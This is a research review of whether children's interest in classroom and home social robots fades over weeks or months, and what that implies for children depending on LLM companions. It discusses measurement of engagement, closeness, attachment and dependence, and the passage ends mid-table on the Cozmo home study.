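# Whether children's engagement with classroom robots fades over months, and what that implies for dependence on LLM companions

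## What do engagement, attachment and dependence mean, and how are they measured in children?

Since the early 2000s, researchers have placed social robots in schools for weeks, and sometimes months, and tracked how children's interest in them changed. A social robot is a physical robot built to interact with people through speech, gaze, gesture or play. Many of the studies used Nao, a small humanoid robot. Children's interest tends to start high and drop after a few weeks. Researchers attribute much of the early enthusiasm to a novelty effect, which is the extra interest a technology attracts because it is new and which fades with exposure.

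An LLM companion is a chatbot, toy or robot that people use for company or emotional support, and that holds open-ended conversations using a large language model (LLM), the technology behind ChatGPT. Some also have memory-based personalisation, meaning they store what a child has said and use it in later conversations. The category is not clearly bounded, because a child can confide in a general-purpose chatbot as easily as in an app sold as a companion. *I am here for you* (2025) asked adolescents and their parents about both.

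A common worry is that some children will come to depend on LLM companions. Children's loss of interest in classroom robots would ease this worry only if LLM companions lose their appeal in the same way, and only if a child who loses interest also stops depending on the companion. Whether that second condition holds depends partly on what "engagement" and "dependence" mean, and researchers have used both words loosely.

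### Use, willingness, closeness and attachment

Engagement is how much and how actively a child interacts with a system. Researchers measure it by use, gaze, speech or a stated wish to continue, and these measures can give different results. Use is the number of sessions or minutes. Willingness to continue is whether the child would carry on if given the choice, and some questionnaires measure it directly. *Children and social robots* (de Jong, van Straten and colleagues, 2018) assembled 17 measures, including one of intention to use the robot. In a school, an adult sets the timetable, so a child can attend every session without wanting to continue.

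Closeness is a child's reported feeling of connection or friendship with the robot or companion. Attachment is a stronger, lasting bond, which shows when the child seeks the other out, turns to it for comfort and is distressed at losing it. A boy who has heard all of a robot's stories may stop asking for it but still call it his friend. If a classmate asks for the robot every day because it has the best games, she may not mind when a different robot replaces it.

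There is some evidence that engagement and closeness vary separately. In *Child–Robot Relationship Formation*, van Straten, Peter and Kühne (2019) reviewed 86 studies of typically developing children with robots that had humanlike features, and found no consistent link between the two. In some studies, highly engaged children also felt close to the robot. In others, engagement varied while closeness did not, or the other way round. The only study that had examined such a link directly reported that more engaged children were keener to befriend the robot. Half the studies had 27 children or fewer, and research teams defined engagement differently, so the review can't rule out a link. But its findings don't justify using engagement as a measure of closeness.

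An experiment with 144 children aged 8 and 9 supports this. In *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (2020), van Straten and colleagues made clear to some of the children that Nao has no human psychology. Those children showed less anthropomorphism (attributing human mental capacities, such as feelings or intentions, to a machine) and trusted the robot less. But they felt no less close to it than the control group did, so a child can apparently know that a robot has no feelings and still consider it a friend.

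### What would show attachment

Attachment has a stricter meaning in developmental psychology than in robotics. John Bowlby, who founded attachment theory, described a kind of control system in which the child keeps track of whether a protective figure is available and goes to that figure when in danger, ill, tired or in a strange place. Psychologists look for four signs, which *Towards Operationalizing Social Bonding in Human-Robot Dyads* (2023) lists as proximity maintenance (the child seeks the figure out and stays near), safe haven (the child goes to the figure for comfort when upset), secure base (the child explores because the figure is there to come back to) and separation distress (the child protests when the figure leaves).

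Mary Ainsworth, whose observations of infants provided tests of the theory, also distinguished attachments from other close bonds. A child may have a lasting and important bond with a particular person and find separation painful, but the bond is an attachment only if the child also looks to that person for security. For example, a child may be fond of a cousin but not turn to that cousin for comfort when frightened.

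Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads*, held a sample of published robot studies against these criteria. None reached attachment. The individual signs have fared unevenly:

- Several studies ran long enough to show that contact with a robot persists. One followed toddlers in a classroom for five months.
- Proximity is on record mostly from homes, for instance in activity logs of how often owners held a companion robot or called its name.
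- The clearest evidence of distress at losing a machine comes from adults, among them bomb-disposal operators whose robots were destroyed and users of companion apps that shut down or changed personality.
- For the safe haven, the nearest approach is a study by Nozawa and colleagues, who left a robot with families for a week and then put the children through a separation and reunion at home. Children touched the robot more during the separation. The design compared children who had a robot with children who had none, so it cannot show that they wanted that robot and no other.
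- The sample contains no test of a robot as a secure base.

Much of the other research assesses attachment indirectly, using measures such as trust, perceived competence or good feeling after a session. *THERAPIST*, a project on a rehabilitation robot for children, used the term very broadly. Its "emotional attachment" score combined questions about whether the robot could see and hear the child with questions such as "Would you like to have a robot at home?", and a child could answer yes to all of them on the first day.

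Mitchell and Jeon, whose review Khan and Blagrove discuss, argue that the strict definition of attachment would exclude the weaker ties that make up most human–robot interaction. They prefer a scale from weak to strong attachment. Khan and Blagrove reply that weaker ties should have their own names. They have the better case when the question is dependence, because comfort-seeking and distress at loss are the relevant signs. They label the five-month toddler study "no relationship to classify" because nobody recorded distress or asked whether the robot mattered to the children, so the label is not evidence that the toddlers didn't care.

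Researchers may have good reason never to run this test. They would have to frighten or upset a child to see whether the child treats the robot as a safe haven, and take the robot away to observe separation distress. Khan and Blagrove argue against staging separations with children and propose waiting for interruptions that happen anyway, such as a breakdown.

### Why heavy use and affection do not amount to dependence

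Dependence is use that a person finds hard to reduce and that also displaces other relationships or ways of coping. Neither heavy use nor affection is enough to show it. A girl who talks to a chatbot for two hours a day may be doing her homework with it, or may stop easily when the holidays start, and children are fond of many things they can do without. Attachment also differs from dependence in this sense, because a child with a secure base uses it to go off and meet other people, whereas dependence reduces contact with them.

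To show dependence, then, a researcher needs to know what happens when the child tries to stop, and what the child did for company and comfort before. Usage logs record neither. Khan and Blagrove propose that a person's body can come to rely on a partner's presence to keep stress in check, so that losing the partner makes stress harder to control. Such a person may honestly report enjoying the companion without knowing that their body relies on it. This account rests mainly on research into bonds between animals and between people, and nobody has yet shown such an effect in a child with a robot or a chatbot. But it explains how a usage log or a cheerful questionnaire answer could miss dependence.

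Questionnaires on AI dependence exist, but they have their own problems. One relevant item is whether people "feel uneasy, anxious, or upset" when they cannot use AI chatbots. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, however, even participants who called themselves dependent disagreed with the items on average. Their median answer on needing chatbots to be always available was 2.5 out of 5, compared with 1 for the other participants. The scales therefore distinguish the two groups, but either they describe something more severe than these users meant by "dependent", or the users apply the word lightly. Other instruments mix dependence with affection. The emotional dependence section of the bonding scale in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) includes both "I am deeply emotionally dependent on interacting with the AI" and "I regard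 this AI as my emotional companion". A contented user with a full social life could agree with the second statement.

*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) analyses first-hand accounts from teenagers. For some of them, the chatbot had become a primary source of emotional validation, which is directly relevant to displacement. The posts cannot be used to estimate how common the problem is, because people who post about relying too much on a chatbot have already decided that they do. The study also warns against using scales designed for parasocial bonds, the one-sided ties that viewers form with television characters, because a chatbot replies to its user.

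### The instruments, and how far to trust them

The best documented measure of closeness for primary-school children is a five-item scale that van Straten, Kühne and colleagues (2020) published in *Closeness, trust, and perceived social support in child-robot relationship formation*. Its items include "Nao is a friend" and "I feel comfortable around Nao". The team tested the scale on 87 Dutch children aged 7 to 11. Each child chatted and played a guessing game with Nao for about eight minutes while an experimenter in the room controlled the robot remotely, either secretly or openly. An interviewer then read out the statements, and the children chose one of five answers for each, from "does not apply at all" to "applies completely".

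The average score on the closeness scale was 4.14 out of 5 after eight minutes. Scores bunched near the maximum like this are known as a ceiling effect. In a study that runs for months, the scale will pick up fading more readily than growth, because a child who starts near the top has almost no room to report a deepening friendship. The team had expected this problem and also tried a set of attachment questions, hoping that asking about a more intense feeling would spread the answers out. The average was 4.13, and the answers were inconsistent with one another. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently a set of items is answered, and researchers usually look for 0.7 or more. The attachment questions scored 0.49, compared with 0.84 for the closeness scale. The team kept the attachment questions only as a cross-check on the other scales.

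High scores may be sincere, or they may come from children's wish to please the adult who brought the robot. Van Straten and colleagues tried to limit this second effect by marking the answer steps with bars of rising height instead of the smiley faces other researchers use, since a smile suggests which answer is the nice one. The scores stayed high, so both explanations remain possible.

*Measuring Young Children's Long-Term Relationships with Social Robots* (Kory Westlund, Park and colleagues, 2018) adapts a picture task for children of 5 or 6, who often cannot read a questionnaire. In the Inclusion of Other in Self task, the child sees seven pairs of circles, from barely touching to almost merged, and points to the pair that fits the relationship. The child does this for the robot and also for a parent, a best friend, a pet or favourite toy, and a bad guy from the movies, so that the robot's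 score can be compared with the others. In the social-relational interview, the child answers questions about what the robot feels, such as whether it would be sad if it had no friends, or whether it really likes the child or is only pretending. The interview measures how far the child sees the robot as a social being, which is nearer to anthropomorphism than to closeness. One question, about sharing secrets, worked badly, probably because some children had learned at home or school that secrets are wrong.

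When 44 children at three Boston-area schools did the circle task, the average ratings were sensible, with parents high and villains low. After a single session, the robot was rated about as close as a friend or a pet. Individual ratings were less stable, and the correlation between children's first and last ratings ranged from 0.22 to 0.39 across the five figures. Kory Westlund and colleagues point out that children do change their minds, and they may well have done so about the robot. But the ratings of parents were unstable too, and it is hard to believe that so many children's feelings about their parents changed that much in two months, so some of the movement must be noise. A trajectory, meaning the path that a score or a level of use follows over time, is therefore safer to read for a group than for one child. That is a problem for one of the team's longer-term hopes, a robot that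 notices when a child has become "too attached" and suggests going to a person for help.

Observation at least avoids the answers children give to please the researcher. Researchers film the sessions and code how long a child looks at the robot, how often the child smiles and how much the child says. But the same behaviour can be interpreted in different ways. In their review, van Straten and colleagues found that different teams had counted smiling as a sign of engagement, of enjoyment and of social presence, the sense of being with someone real. They also found that children's own reports and observers' records often led to different results. They concluded that behaviour is a poor measure of feelings like closeness, and built questionnaires. Khan and Blagrove instead trust behaviour over self-report. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different behaviour.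 A frightened child fetching the robot is much less ambiguous than a child smiling during a game.

Usage logs are a reliable count of minutes, but they are evidence of a bond only where contact is voluntary and has no other purpose. Khan and Blagrove therefore exclude continued use of a device that a person needs for something else, such as a smartphone. A general-purpose chatbot raises the same difficulty. If a child does fractions with it at five o'clock and confides in it at ten, the log records two sessions but not their different purposes.

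Long-term studies differ in how much contact each child has with the robot. The Boston study lasted two months and gave each child seven sessions, though an earlier account of the project put the number at ten. The toddlers whom Khan and Blagrove discuss had 45 sessions in five months. When a whole class shares one robot, each child may have little contact with it even over a long study, since half an hour a day split among 25 children is a little over a minute each. Van Straten and colleagues therefore advise researchers who want to know when novelty wears off to consider the number and length of encounters, how many people take part and how complex the robot's behaviour is. A child who uses a chatbot every evening has as many sessions in a week as each child in the Boston study had in two months.

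## What happened when robots stayed in schools for weeks or months?

When children are free to approach a robot or ignore it, researchers can see interest fade as fewer children gather around it. They need other signs, such as fewer smiles, if a teacher schedules the sessions. Much of the evidence from robots that children could approach freely comes from Japan, where Takayuki Kanda and colleagues at the research institute ATR took Robovie, a 1.2-metre-tall wheeled robot with two arms and a head, into elementary schools.

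### Robovie in a corridor and in a classroom

The team published a two-week trial in 2004. Two identical Robovies stood in a corridor between three sixth-grade classrooms, and 109 pupils aged 11 and 12 could play with them during recess on nine school days. The robots spoke English, and the team hoped the children would pick some up. Each pupil wore a nameplate with a wireless tag so the robots could detect who was nearby.

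Kanda and Ishiguro (2005), in the *Proceedings of the Symposium on Robot Companions*, divide the two weeks into three phases. On the first day, children pushed one another to get in front of the robots and spoke to them in loud voices. The crowd then thinned, but for the rest of that week somebody was always there. In the second week the robots began to spend time alone, and near the end no child was around them for half of the available time. The children who still came played much as they had in the first week, but they came less often.

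These figures describe the children as a group, and many came with friends. First-graders, who also took part in the trial, spent 63% of their time with the robots in the company of at least one friend, and sixth-graders spent 72%. When one child stops coming, a friend may stop too without having tired of the robot. Children may also come on the first day because a friend does. Attendance can therefore halve without the typical child's interest falling by half.

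The children who stayed may also have benefited. Time spent with the robots in the second week was associated with better scores on a short English listening test, but time in the first week was not. The overall gains were small, less than ten percentage points.

For the next trial, the team designed the robot to give children reasons to return. *A Two-Month Field Trial in an Elementary School for Long-Term Human-Robot Interaction* (Kanda, Sato and colleagues, 2007) describes a Robovie that called children by name, and showed them more behaviours and told them more "personal matters" the longer they spent with it. It had a hundred behaviours, including handshakes, hugs, songs and rock-paper-scissors. A newcomer saw at most ten of them, while a child who had spent more than 180 minutes with the robot could see them all. After 120 minutes Robovie would tell a child that it liked chatting, after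 180 that it disliked the cold, after 420 that it liked the class teacher, and after 540 that it liked the Hanshin Tigers, a baseball team. Kanda and Ishiguro call this pseudo-learning, because the robot only counted minutes and released what the team had already programmed.

In one fifth-grade classroom, 37 pupils aged 10 and 11 could play with Robovie during the 30-minute recess after lunch on 32 days over two months, a total of 16 hours shared by the whole class. Robovie would talk about the Hanshin Tigers only to a child who had spent nine of those hours with it.

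For the first two weeks, someone was with the robot Robovie almost all the time, although the group around it was already shrinking. From the third week to the seventh, about ten children came near it each day, and some of them played. More children came when it rained, because those who usually went outside stayed in. Otherwise the number gradually fell, and Robovie spent more of the recess alone.

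The personal matters first came up in the fourth week and became a craze. One girl told a friend that Robovie would share a secret with anyone who played with it for long enough. Another child asked it for a secret. When a third asked and the robot didn't share one, a classmate passed on a secret it had told them earlier. New behaviours also drew attention. If a child covered Robovie's eyes, it brushed the obstacle away and said "I can't see", and many children then wanted to try this.

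On the first day of the eighth week, the teacher announced that Robovie would leave at the end of the ninth. After that, more children gathered around it, and they wrote a list of its secrets on the blackboard. The number who played with it did not rise, and many of those who came only watched. Kanda and Ishiguro attributed the increase to the announcement. If they are right, the number of children gathering around a robot can recover for reasons that have little to do with its behaviour.

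Kanda and colleagues concluded that Robovie had kept interacting with many children for two months and seemed to have formed friendly relationships with them. The result was more modest than that wording suggests, since ten of the 37 children visited the robot each day and not all of them played with it. Engagement still held up better than in the corridor trial, where the robots stood idle half the time by the end of the second week. But the trials differed in many ways, including that the classroom robot served one class instead of three and stood in the children's own room, so the comparison can't show how much the secrets contributed. The thresholds also meant that the children who came most often met a more varied robot, which makes the result harder to interpret.

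### Robovie in the science room

Komatsubara, Shiomi and colleagues later put Robovie in a school science room, where fifth-graders could talk to it in the breaks around their lessons (*Can a Social Robot Help Children's Understanding of Science in Classrooms?*). They programmed it to quiz children on what they had just learned. A human operator handled speech recognition because the automatic system was too unreliable in a noisy school. The researchers ran the trial twice, each time for two weeks and with two of the four fifth-grade classes.

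Many children gathered to answer the quizzes in the first week, but the groups were smaller by the second. Nearly everyone still greeted the robot and wanted to hear it say their name, but only about half kept joining in. Of the 114 pupils, 68 heard at least one quiz, and those 68 heard an average of 2.7. The quizzes made no measurable difference to test scores.

One girl heard 11 quizzes. She talked to Robovie in every break, stayed for about fifteen minutes on the last day, showed it her textbook and asked for more questions. After the school held a farewell party for the robot, she went to greet it again. Her interest seems to have grown rather than faded, but she spent only about 30 minutes with Robovie over the whole trial.

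Shiomi, Kanda and colleagues, in *Can a Social Robot Stimulate Science Curiosity in Classrooms?*, kept Robovie in a science room for a month and presented it as a transfer student who knew a lot about science. Each class had seven science lessons followed by a break, and could also visit during six morning breaks and six lunch breaks of ten minutes each, for a total of roughly three to four hours with the robot. In the first two weeks, children crowded round and asked whether it knew their names. From the third week, the crowd was smaller. Almost all the children still said hello, but about half stayed to talk.

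The remaining children also changed how they used the robot. Early on, many interrupted it or tested whether it knew what the teacher had just taught. Later they listened more. Children asked 30 science questions in the first half of the month and 27 in the second, and the number on topics beyond their lessons rose from 8 to 11. Judged by the number of children using the robot, interest fell in the third week, but the number of science questions hardly changed. Only 19 of the 114 children asked these questions, so they don't represent the year group, but they show how much the size of the decline depends on what a researcher counts.

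Children also have to compete for a shared robot. When a break began, a group of active children would run to Robovie while quieter ones watched and waited for them to leave before taking a turn. When the crowd was smaller, some children got their first proper chance to talk to the robot. In a trial with one robot and a hundred pupils, the early figures may therefore understate the shy children's interest, which would make the later fall in interest look larger than it was.

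The quiz trial and the month-long trial should not count as fully independent results. Both involved 114 fifth-graders in four classes studying pendulums and human birth, and some or all of the children may have been the same. Shiomi and colleagues worked at Higashi-Hikari elementary school, where the robot project was planned to last 14 months, according to Engadget's *Robovie the talking robot gets schooled by elementary students* (2013). The data on children's interest cover a few weeks of that period.

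### Toddlers who grew more interested

The clearest exception to the pattern is the toddler study that Khan and Blagrove discuss. In *Socialization between toddlers and robots at an early childhood education center*, Tanaka, Cicourel and Movellan (2007) describe bringing QRIO, a humanoid prototype about 58 centimetres tall, into a room of about a dozen toddlers at a University of California, San Diego childcare centre. They held 45 sessions between March and July 2005. The study concentrated on ages 18 to 24 months because children that young have no fixed ideas about robots. Sessions averaged 50 minutes and ended when the battery ran low and the robot lay down in a sleeping posture. QRIO stayed in one of three play areas, and the children could leave whenever they liked.

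The team wanted to know whether a robot could get past what roboticists called the ten-hour barrier, a rule of thumb that people lose interest in a commercial robot after spending less than ten hours with it in total. The figure came from discussions at a 2004 workshop, so it is based more on shared experience than on measurement.

To track interest, the researchers borrowed a method from market research. Five students who did not know the purpose of the study watched video of 15 randomly chosen sessions and turned a dial as the interaction between the children and QRIO seemed to get better or worse. The students' ratings agreed well once they were smoothed over about five minutes, with a correlation of 0.80.

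QRIO used its full range of behaviour for the first 27 sessions, and the ratings rose steadily. During the first ten, however, the robot could do many impressive things but did not seem to respond to the children. When a human operator tried to make it wave at a particular child, the child had gone by the time the arm moved. So from session 11 the team programmed QRIO to giggle as soon as anyone touched its head. The children could now see that it responded to them, and the giggle started interactions for the rest of the study.

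For the next 15 sessions the team made QRIO predictable, and the ratings dropped sharply. In the first six, the robot danced to the same song 20 times in a row, with ten seconds of silence between replays. Ratings fell from one session to the next and also within each session, mostly in the first ten minutes. It made no significant difference whether QRIO performed an expensively choreographed dance that day or moved in response to what its cameras picked up. In the remaining nine sessions the operator helped with the dancing, for example by choosing when it began and ended, but this did not revive the children's interest. For the last three sessions of the study, the team restored the full range of behaviour, and the ratings returned to their earlier level.

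This trajectory rules out a simple decay in which interest falls as exposure grows. The interaction was better at session 27 than at session 5, and better at session 45 than at session 35, even though the children had spent more time around QRIO by each later session. The results are still consistent with a narrower claim, that interest in a fixed set of behaviours wears off. The 20 replays of one song are an extreme case of this. The corridor Robovies may be a milder one, since they had none of the classroom robot's mechanisms for gradually releasing new material.

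The number of times children touched QRIO rose, fell and rose again in step with the ratings. When toddlers touch each other on purpose, they mostly touch the arms and hands. In the first session, the places they touched on the robot didn't resemble this pattern at all, but by the last session they matched it almost perfectly. The children also hugged QRIO more as the months passed. They hugged a lifeless toy robot in the same room often at first and then less and less, and they never hugged the room's teddy bear while QRIO was there. When QRIO lay down at the end of a session, children would put a blanket over it and say "night-night".

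Toddlers change a great deal in five months, so some of the early rise in the study could reflect children becoming more sociable with everyone, but growing up cannot explain the fall and recovery. The evidence for the recovery comes from three sessions at most, and the students may not have rated all three. The students also watched the robot repeat one song 20 times, which may have led them to rate the scene as dull whatever the children were doing. Tanaka was both the operator and the coder of the touches, although an independent coder's results correlated with his at 0.85.

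The operator sent QRIO a brief instruction every 141 seconds on average, such as a direction to walk in or a suggestion to sit down. Tanaka and colleagues consider this a minor contribution, because the instructions did little more than vary the robot's behaviour when it was idle, turn it toward the middle of the room and keep it from bumping into things. But the children responded to variety, and the operator supplied part of it. The team also changed the robot when it was failing, as with the giggle. The result therefore does not show that QRIO would have held the toddlers' interest without people adjusting it.

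*Long-Term Integration of a Robot in an Inclusive Daycare* (Rixen, Gerling and Bruno, 2026) reports a different outcome in a similar setting, a German daycare for about 45 disabled and non-disabled children aged one to six. Rixen worked there as a caregiver one day a week for eight months before bringing in the robot, Nao, which was present on 14 Mondays over about four months in 2025. Its main function was to speak the message represented by a symbol card that a child held up, such as a wish to go to the garden. The researchers intended this partly as a voice for children who did not speak.

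All but one of the children showed strong interest at first, and the one who was frightened approached the robot, Nao, on its second visit. Over the next ten or so sessions, the children used it less and less, and fewer of them went to it unprompted. By the last two visits, children still always joined in when Rixen set the robot up, but each interacted with it only a few times. Over the same months, their play with it became more inventive. In one game, two children spent almost half an hour showing Nao cards and acting out whatever it said, including running to the garden and back. In another, the robot was a princess in a story about knights. The caregivers, meanwhile, became more willing to include Nao. Earlier they had put it away when they wanted a calm group, but by the end they let it speak in the morning circle and say the words before a meal.

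Rixen and colleagues relied on notes that one observer wrote during breaks and after leaving the building, and did not count anything. On sunny days the children were also often outside, where the robot could not go. The contrast with QRIO is still informative. Nao did much the same thing every Monday. The main changes were a louder voice and, after excited children kept knocking it over, a sitting position. The children added variety through pretend play, but they still used the robot less often over time.

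### Lessons on a timetable

*Robots Tutoring Children* (Serholt and Barendregt, 2016) describes a trial in a Swedish primary school, where a Nao torso at an interactive table in a small room taught map reading to one pupil at a time. The sessions took place during ordinary lessons, so pupils could not drift away as those in the Japanese corridor had. The trial ran for three and a half months with 43 pupils. The analysis covers the 30 pupils, aged 10 to 13, who completed at least three map sessions.

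The robot opened each session by greeting the pupil by name and asking whether the pupil was ready to begin. From the second session on, it also praised something from the previous one. Serholt and Barendregt coded 225 reactions to these openings on video, counting a look at the robot's face, a smile, a spoken reply or a nod as social engagement. The researchers had told the pupils beforehand that the robot could not understand speech, but many still answered it. One said, "I know you can't hear me, but I'm talking to you anyway."

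Pupils' responses to the greeting declined slowly over the three sessions in every category, and their responses to the question declined less clearly. When the robot praised them, pupils smiled and spoke a little less the second time, while looks and gestures held steady or rose slightly. They seemed keener to get on with the map. A few pupils who had been very sociable, most of them 13-year-olds, eventually ignored the robot altogether, apparently because it could do less than they had expected.

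This is a mild decline, but the true one was probably larger. The analysis leaves out pupils who did not complete three map sessions, which would include any who had lost interest. Exposure was also light. Each session took 10 to 40 minutes, so three sessions took between half an hour and two hours in a trial that lasted more than three months. Pupils also played a separate game with the robot in pairs, which the analysis does not cover.

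In Finland, the teachers decided how to use the robot. For *Learning and Teaching Experiences with a Persuasive Social Robot in Primary School*, Ahtinen and Kaipainen followed a school for four months in 2018 as it began teaching languages with a Nao robot and an app. They observed a class of 20 pupils aged 9 and 10 for two hours once a month and collected 49 diary entries from three teachers. Often two to four pupils spent 5 to 15 minutes with the robot in the corridor, repeating words after it and then trying a short dialogue.

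In Ahtinen and Kaipainen's study, the robot's presence alone excited the class at first. That wore off, and one teacher said it was "no longer a surprise element" unless she had planned an activity with it. But the pupils stayed highly motivated to learn with it to the end. They also hugged and tickled it, and wrote and filmed a story about it. These findings rest on observation notes and the impressions of teachers and parents, and the teacher of the observed class was an enthusiast. Technical faults dampened the enthusiasm of two of the three teachers but seemed to bother the pupils less, though one pupil did not want to try again after the robot had failed to understand. The study is useful evidence that a class can still like a robot after four months, but how much interest fell is unknown because nobody measured it at the start and again at the end.

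### How consistent is the decline?

| Trial | Children | Time with the robot | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, Japan (Kanda and Ishiguro) | 109, aged 11–12 | Recess on 9 days in two weeks | Robots alone half the time near the end |
| Classroom, Japan (Kanda and colleagues) | 37, aged 10–11 | 16 hours for the class in two months | About ten visitors a day from week 3, drifting down until the farewell |
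| Science quizzes, Japan (Komatsubara and colleagues) | 114 fifth-graders | Breaks over two weeks; 30 minutes for the keenest child | Smaller groups in week 2; 46 children never took part |
| Science room, Japan (Shiomi and colleagues) | 114 fifth-graders | 3–4 hours per class in a month | Smaller crowd from week 3; science questions nearly steady |
| QRIO, United States (Tanaka and colleagues) | About 12 toddlers | About 37 hours for the room in five months | Rise, fall during repetition, recovery |
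| Map tutor, Sweden (Serholt and Barendregt) | 30 analysed, aged 10–13 | Three sessions of 10–40 minutes in 3.5 months | Slight fall in social responses |
| Language robot, Finland (Ahtinen and Kaipainen) | 20, aged 9–10 | Lessons over four months, often 5–15 minutes in small groups | Novelty wore off; motivation stayed high |
| Daycare, Germany (Rixen and colleagues) | About 45, aged 1–6 | 14 Mondays in about four months | Less use, more inventive play |

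Interest fell in some respect in every trial, though in QRIO's it fell only while the robot was repetitive. In trials where children could come and go, the crowd was usually shrinking within two or three weeks. How far interest falls is much less certain, because every team measured something different and two took no counts. Four of the eight trials also came from one research group using one robot, and two of those four may have included some of the same pupils.

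The excitement of the first days reliably disappeared, but children rarely lost interest completely. In the classroom, some children were still coming to Robovie in the seventh week, before anyone had told them that it would leave. About half of the fifth-graders still stopped to talk to the robot after it had been in the science room for a month, and the Finnish pupils were still willing to learn with Nao after four months.

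Few of the studies combine months of duration with many hours of exposure. The Swedish trial lasted longer than the two-month classroom trial, but the analysed sessions gave each pupil two hours at most. The Boston study has the same limitation. QRIO's 45 sessions offered enough time for a child to pass the ten-hour barrier, but the toddlers wandered in and out, and the ratings describe the group. The daycare robot was in the building all day on 14 days but sat alone for much of that time. In *ABii at School*, a pilot with 24 young pupils in an American public school, researchers ran a commercial robot tutor for eight weeks before handing it over to the teachers. The paper, too, describes the long-term effects of such robots in real schools as poorly understood.

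The trials therefore suggest that when a class shares a robot with a limited repertoire, and has a playground or other children to turn to, fewer children will gather around the robot after a few weeks. The trials do not establish that a child with a robot to herself for an hour a day would tire of it as quickly. The toddlers' response to QRIO is a reason for doubt, because their interaction with the robot improved with more exposure as long as it kept doing different things.

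## Do all children lose interest at the same rate?

In the autumn of 2019, several hundred Dutch children aged 8 and 9 each received a robot to use at home for eight weeks. They had no teacher's timetable to follow and no classmates waiting for a turn, so the study comes closer than the school trials to showing how children use a robot of their own. It is also large enough to follow individual children as well as the group.

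The robot was Cozmo, a toy that looks like a small bulldozer with a screen for a face. It drives around by itself, looks happy or angry, and plays built-in games. Children can also program it. It makes speech-like sounds but cannot hold a conversation. Cozmo only works when connected to a phone or tablet, so each family also received a tablet.

### A robot at home for eight weeks

*How Does Children's Anthropomorphism of a Social Robot Develop Over Time?* (Kühne, Peter and colleagues, 2024) describes how the research company Kantar Netherlands recruited families for the panel. Of 1,574 eligible families, 688 agreed to take part, 570 filled in a first questionnaire, and 400 answered at least one of the five that followed. The project's papers draw on different parts of this panel, with 321 children for use of the robot, 342 for anthropomorphism and 400 for companionship. More than half of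 the eligible families did not sign up, so participating children may have been keener on robots than most.

The children answered the first of six questionnaires before they had met Cozmo, after watching a 26-second video of it moving around and picking up a cube. Once the robot arrived, they played with it for 30 minutes and answered the questions again. The other four questionnaires followed about two weeks apart, and nobody prompted the children to play in between. The researchers also collected usage data from the robot. The children kept Cozmo when the study ended, so nobody observed how they would have reacted to losing it.

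According to the University of Amsterdam (2022), 82% of the 570 children said beforehand that they would be interested in using the robot at home. Their interest depended on whether they expected it to be fun, how they thought their parents would react and whether their friends would use one too, but not on how useful or easy to use they thought it was.

Most of the children used Cozmo for the first two weeks. Use then fell quickly, and *Children's Acceptance of a Domestic Social Robot* (2024) reports the steepest drop after two to four weeks. De Jong and colleagues report that slightly under 30% of the children used the robot consistently for the full eight weeks. Most either stopped using it or used it on and off.

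Interest in Cozmo dropped about as soon as it did in the Japanese schools, where the crowd around Robovie was usually shrinking within two or three weeks. Sharing a robot with a whole class can't be the only reason interest drops so soon. But Cozmo, like the robots in most of the school trials, had a limited repertoire, so the drop is weak evidence about whether children would lose interest in a machine that can talk about anything.

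Children who alternated between ignoring the robot and playing with it are easy to miscount. A boy who ignores Cozmo for three weeks and then plays with it all Sunday would seem to have quit in one questionnaire and to be an active user in the next. The University of Amsterdam quotes de Jong comparing this pattern to how many children treat their other toys.

When children did not use Cozmo, the strongest reasons were competition from other toys and a lack of motivation to play with it. According to the University of Amsterdam, the decline did not seem to come from novelty wearing off or from disappointed expectations. That distinction is hard to accept in full, because "lack of motivation" nearly restates what it should explain, and the novelty may have worn off for a child who no longer feels like playing, even if she doesn't describe it that way. Competition from other toys is more informative,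 since it implies that a robot's appeal depends partly on what else is in the house.

The roughly 90 children who kept using Cozmo are the most relevant to the question of dependence. The 30% figure shows how many children persisted, but not whether they played for five minutes a week or an hour a day, or whether their use was rising. The questionnaires would not reliably show this either, because *Children's Acceptance of a Domestic Social Robot* found that children's own reports captured the general pattern of use well but were less suitable for measuring exact amounts.

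### Did companionship build on itself?

A child's bond with a robot might deepen through feedback. Seeing the robot as a companion may strengthen the child's feeling that somebody is there, and that feeling may in turn make the robot seem more of a companion. *Robots as social companions?* (Sharan, Peter and colleagues, 2025) tested for such links in five waves of the Cozmo panel.

They first used a cross-lagged panel model to test whether children's answers in one wave predicted their answers in the next. Perceived companionship predicted a stronger sense of social presence two weeks later about half the time. Social presence generally did not predict greater companionship.

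A well-known weakness of this type of model is that stable differences between children can look like a process that unfolds within each child. Some children, for example, are enthusiastic about everything and give high answers to both sets of questions in every wave. Sharan and colleagues therefore ran a second version with random intercepts, which compares each child with his or her own usual level. They found no consistent link between a child reporting more companionship than usual in one wave and an unusually strong sense of presence in the next, or the reverse.

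The panel offers no good evidence that companionship and presence reinforce each other in a spiral. But both models estimate a relationship for the children as a group, so a few children could have experienced such a spiral without producing a consistent link overall.

### Two groups behind one average

Kühne and colleagues looked more directly at whether children followed different paths. They measured anthropomorphism by having children rate four statements, including "Cozmo can be happy and angry" and "Cozmo can think for itself", from 1 ("does not apply at all") to 5 ("applies completely"). These scores measure children's beliefs about Cozmo, and a child could believe it had feelings and still stop using it.

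The average rose from 2.88 before contact to 3.42 after the first half-hour of play. It was 3.43 two weeks later, then fell to 3.28, 3.24 and finally 3.22, reversing a little over a third of the initial rise.

Kühne and colleagues used latent class growth analysis to check whether this average described the children well. Each child's six scores can be drawn as a line on a chart, giving 342 lines. A single average line sums them up well if they have similar shapes, but it may resemble none of them if some rise while others fall. Latent class growth analysis looks for a small number of typical lines that together fit the data better than one line does. The researchers choose how many lines to look for, and the software estimates the shape of each one and the probability that each child belongs to it. The groups are called latent, or hidden, because nobody sorts the children beforehand by age,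 sex or anything else.

In this study, three quantities described each line:

score = starting level + first jump × share of the jump that remains

The first jump is the change from before contact to just after it. The share of that jump remaining is 0 before contact and 1 just after it, and the software estimates the share from the data for the later waves. For all the children together, the starting level was 2.88, the jump was 0.54 and the share remaining after eight weeks was 0.63, which gives a level of 2.88 + 0.54 × 0.63 = 3.22 at eight weeks.

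With two lines, the analysis separated a group of 266 children from a group of 76. Putting the published estimates into the formula gives the following paths:

| When | All children, measured average | Group of 266, estimated | Group of 76, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before contact | 2.88 | 3.10 | 2.14 |
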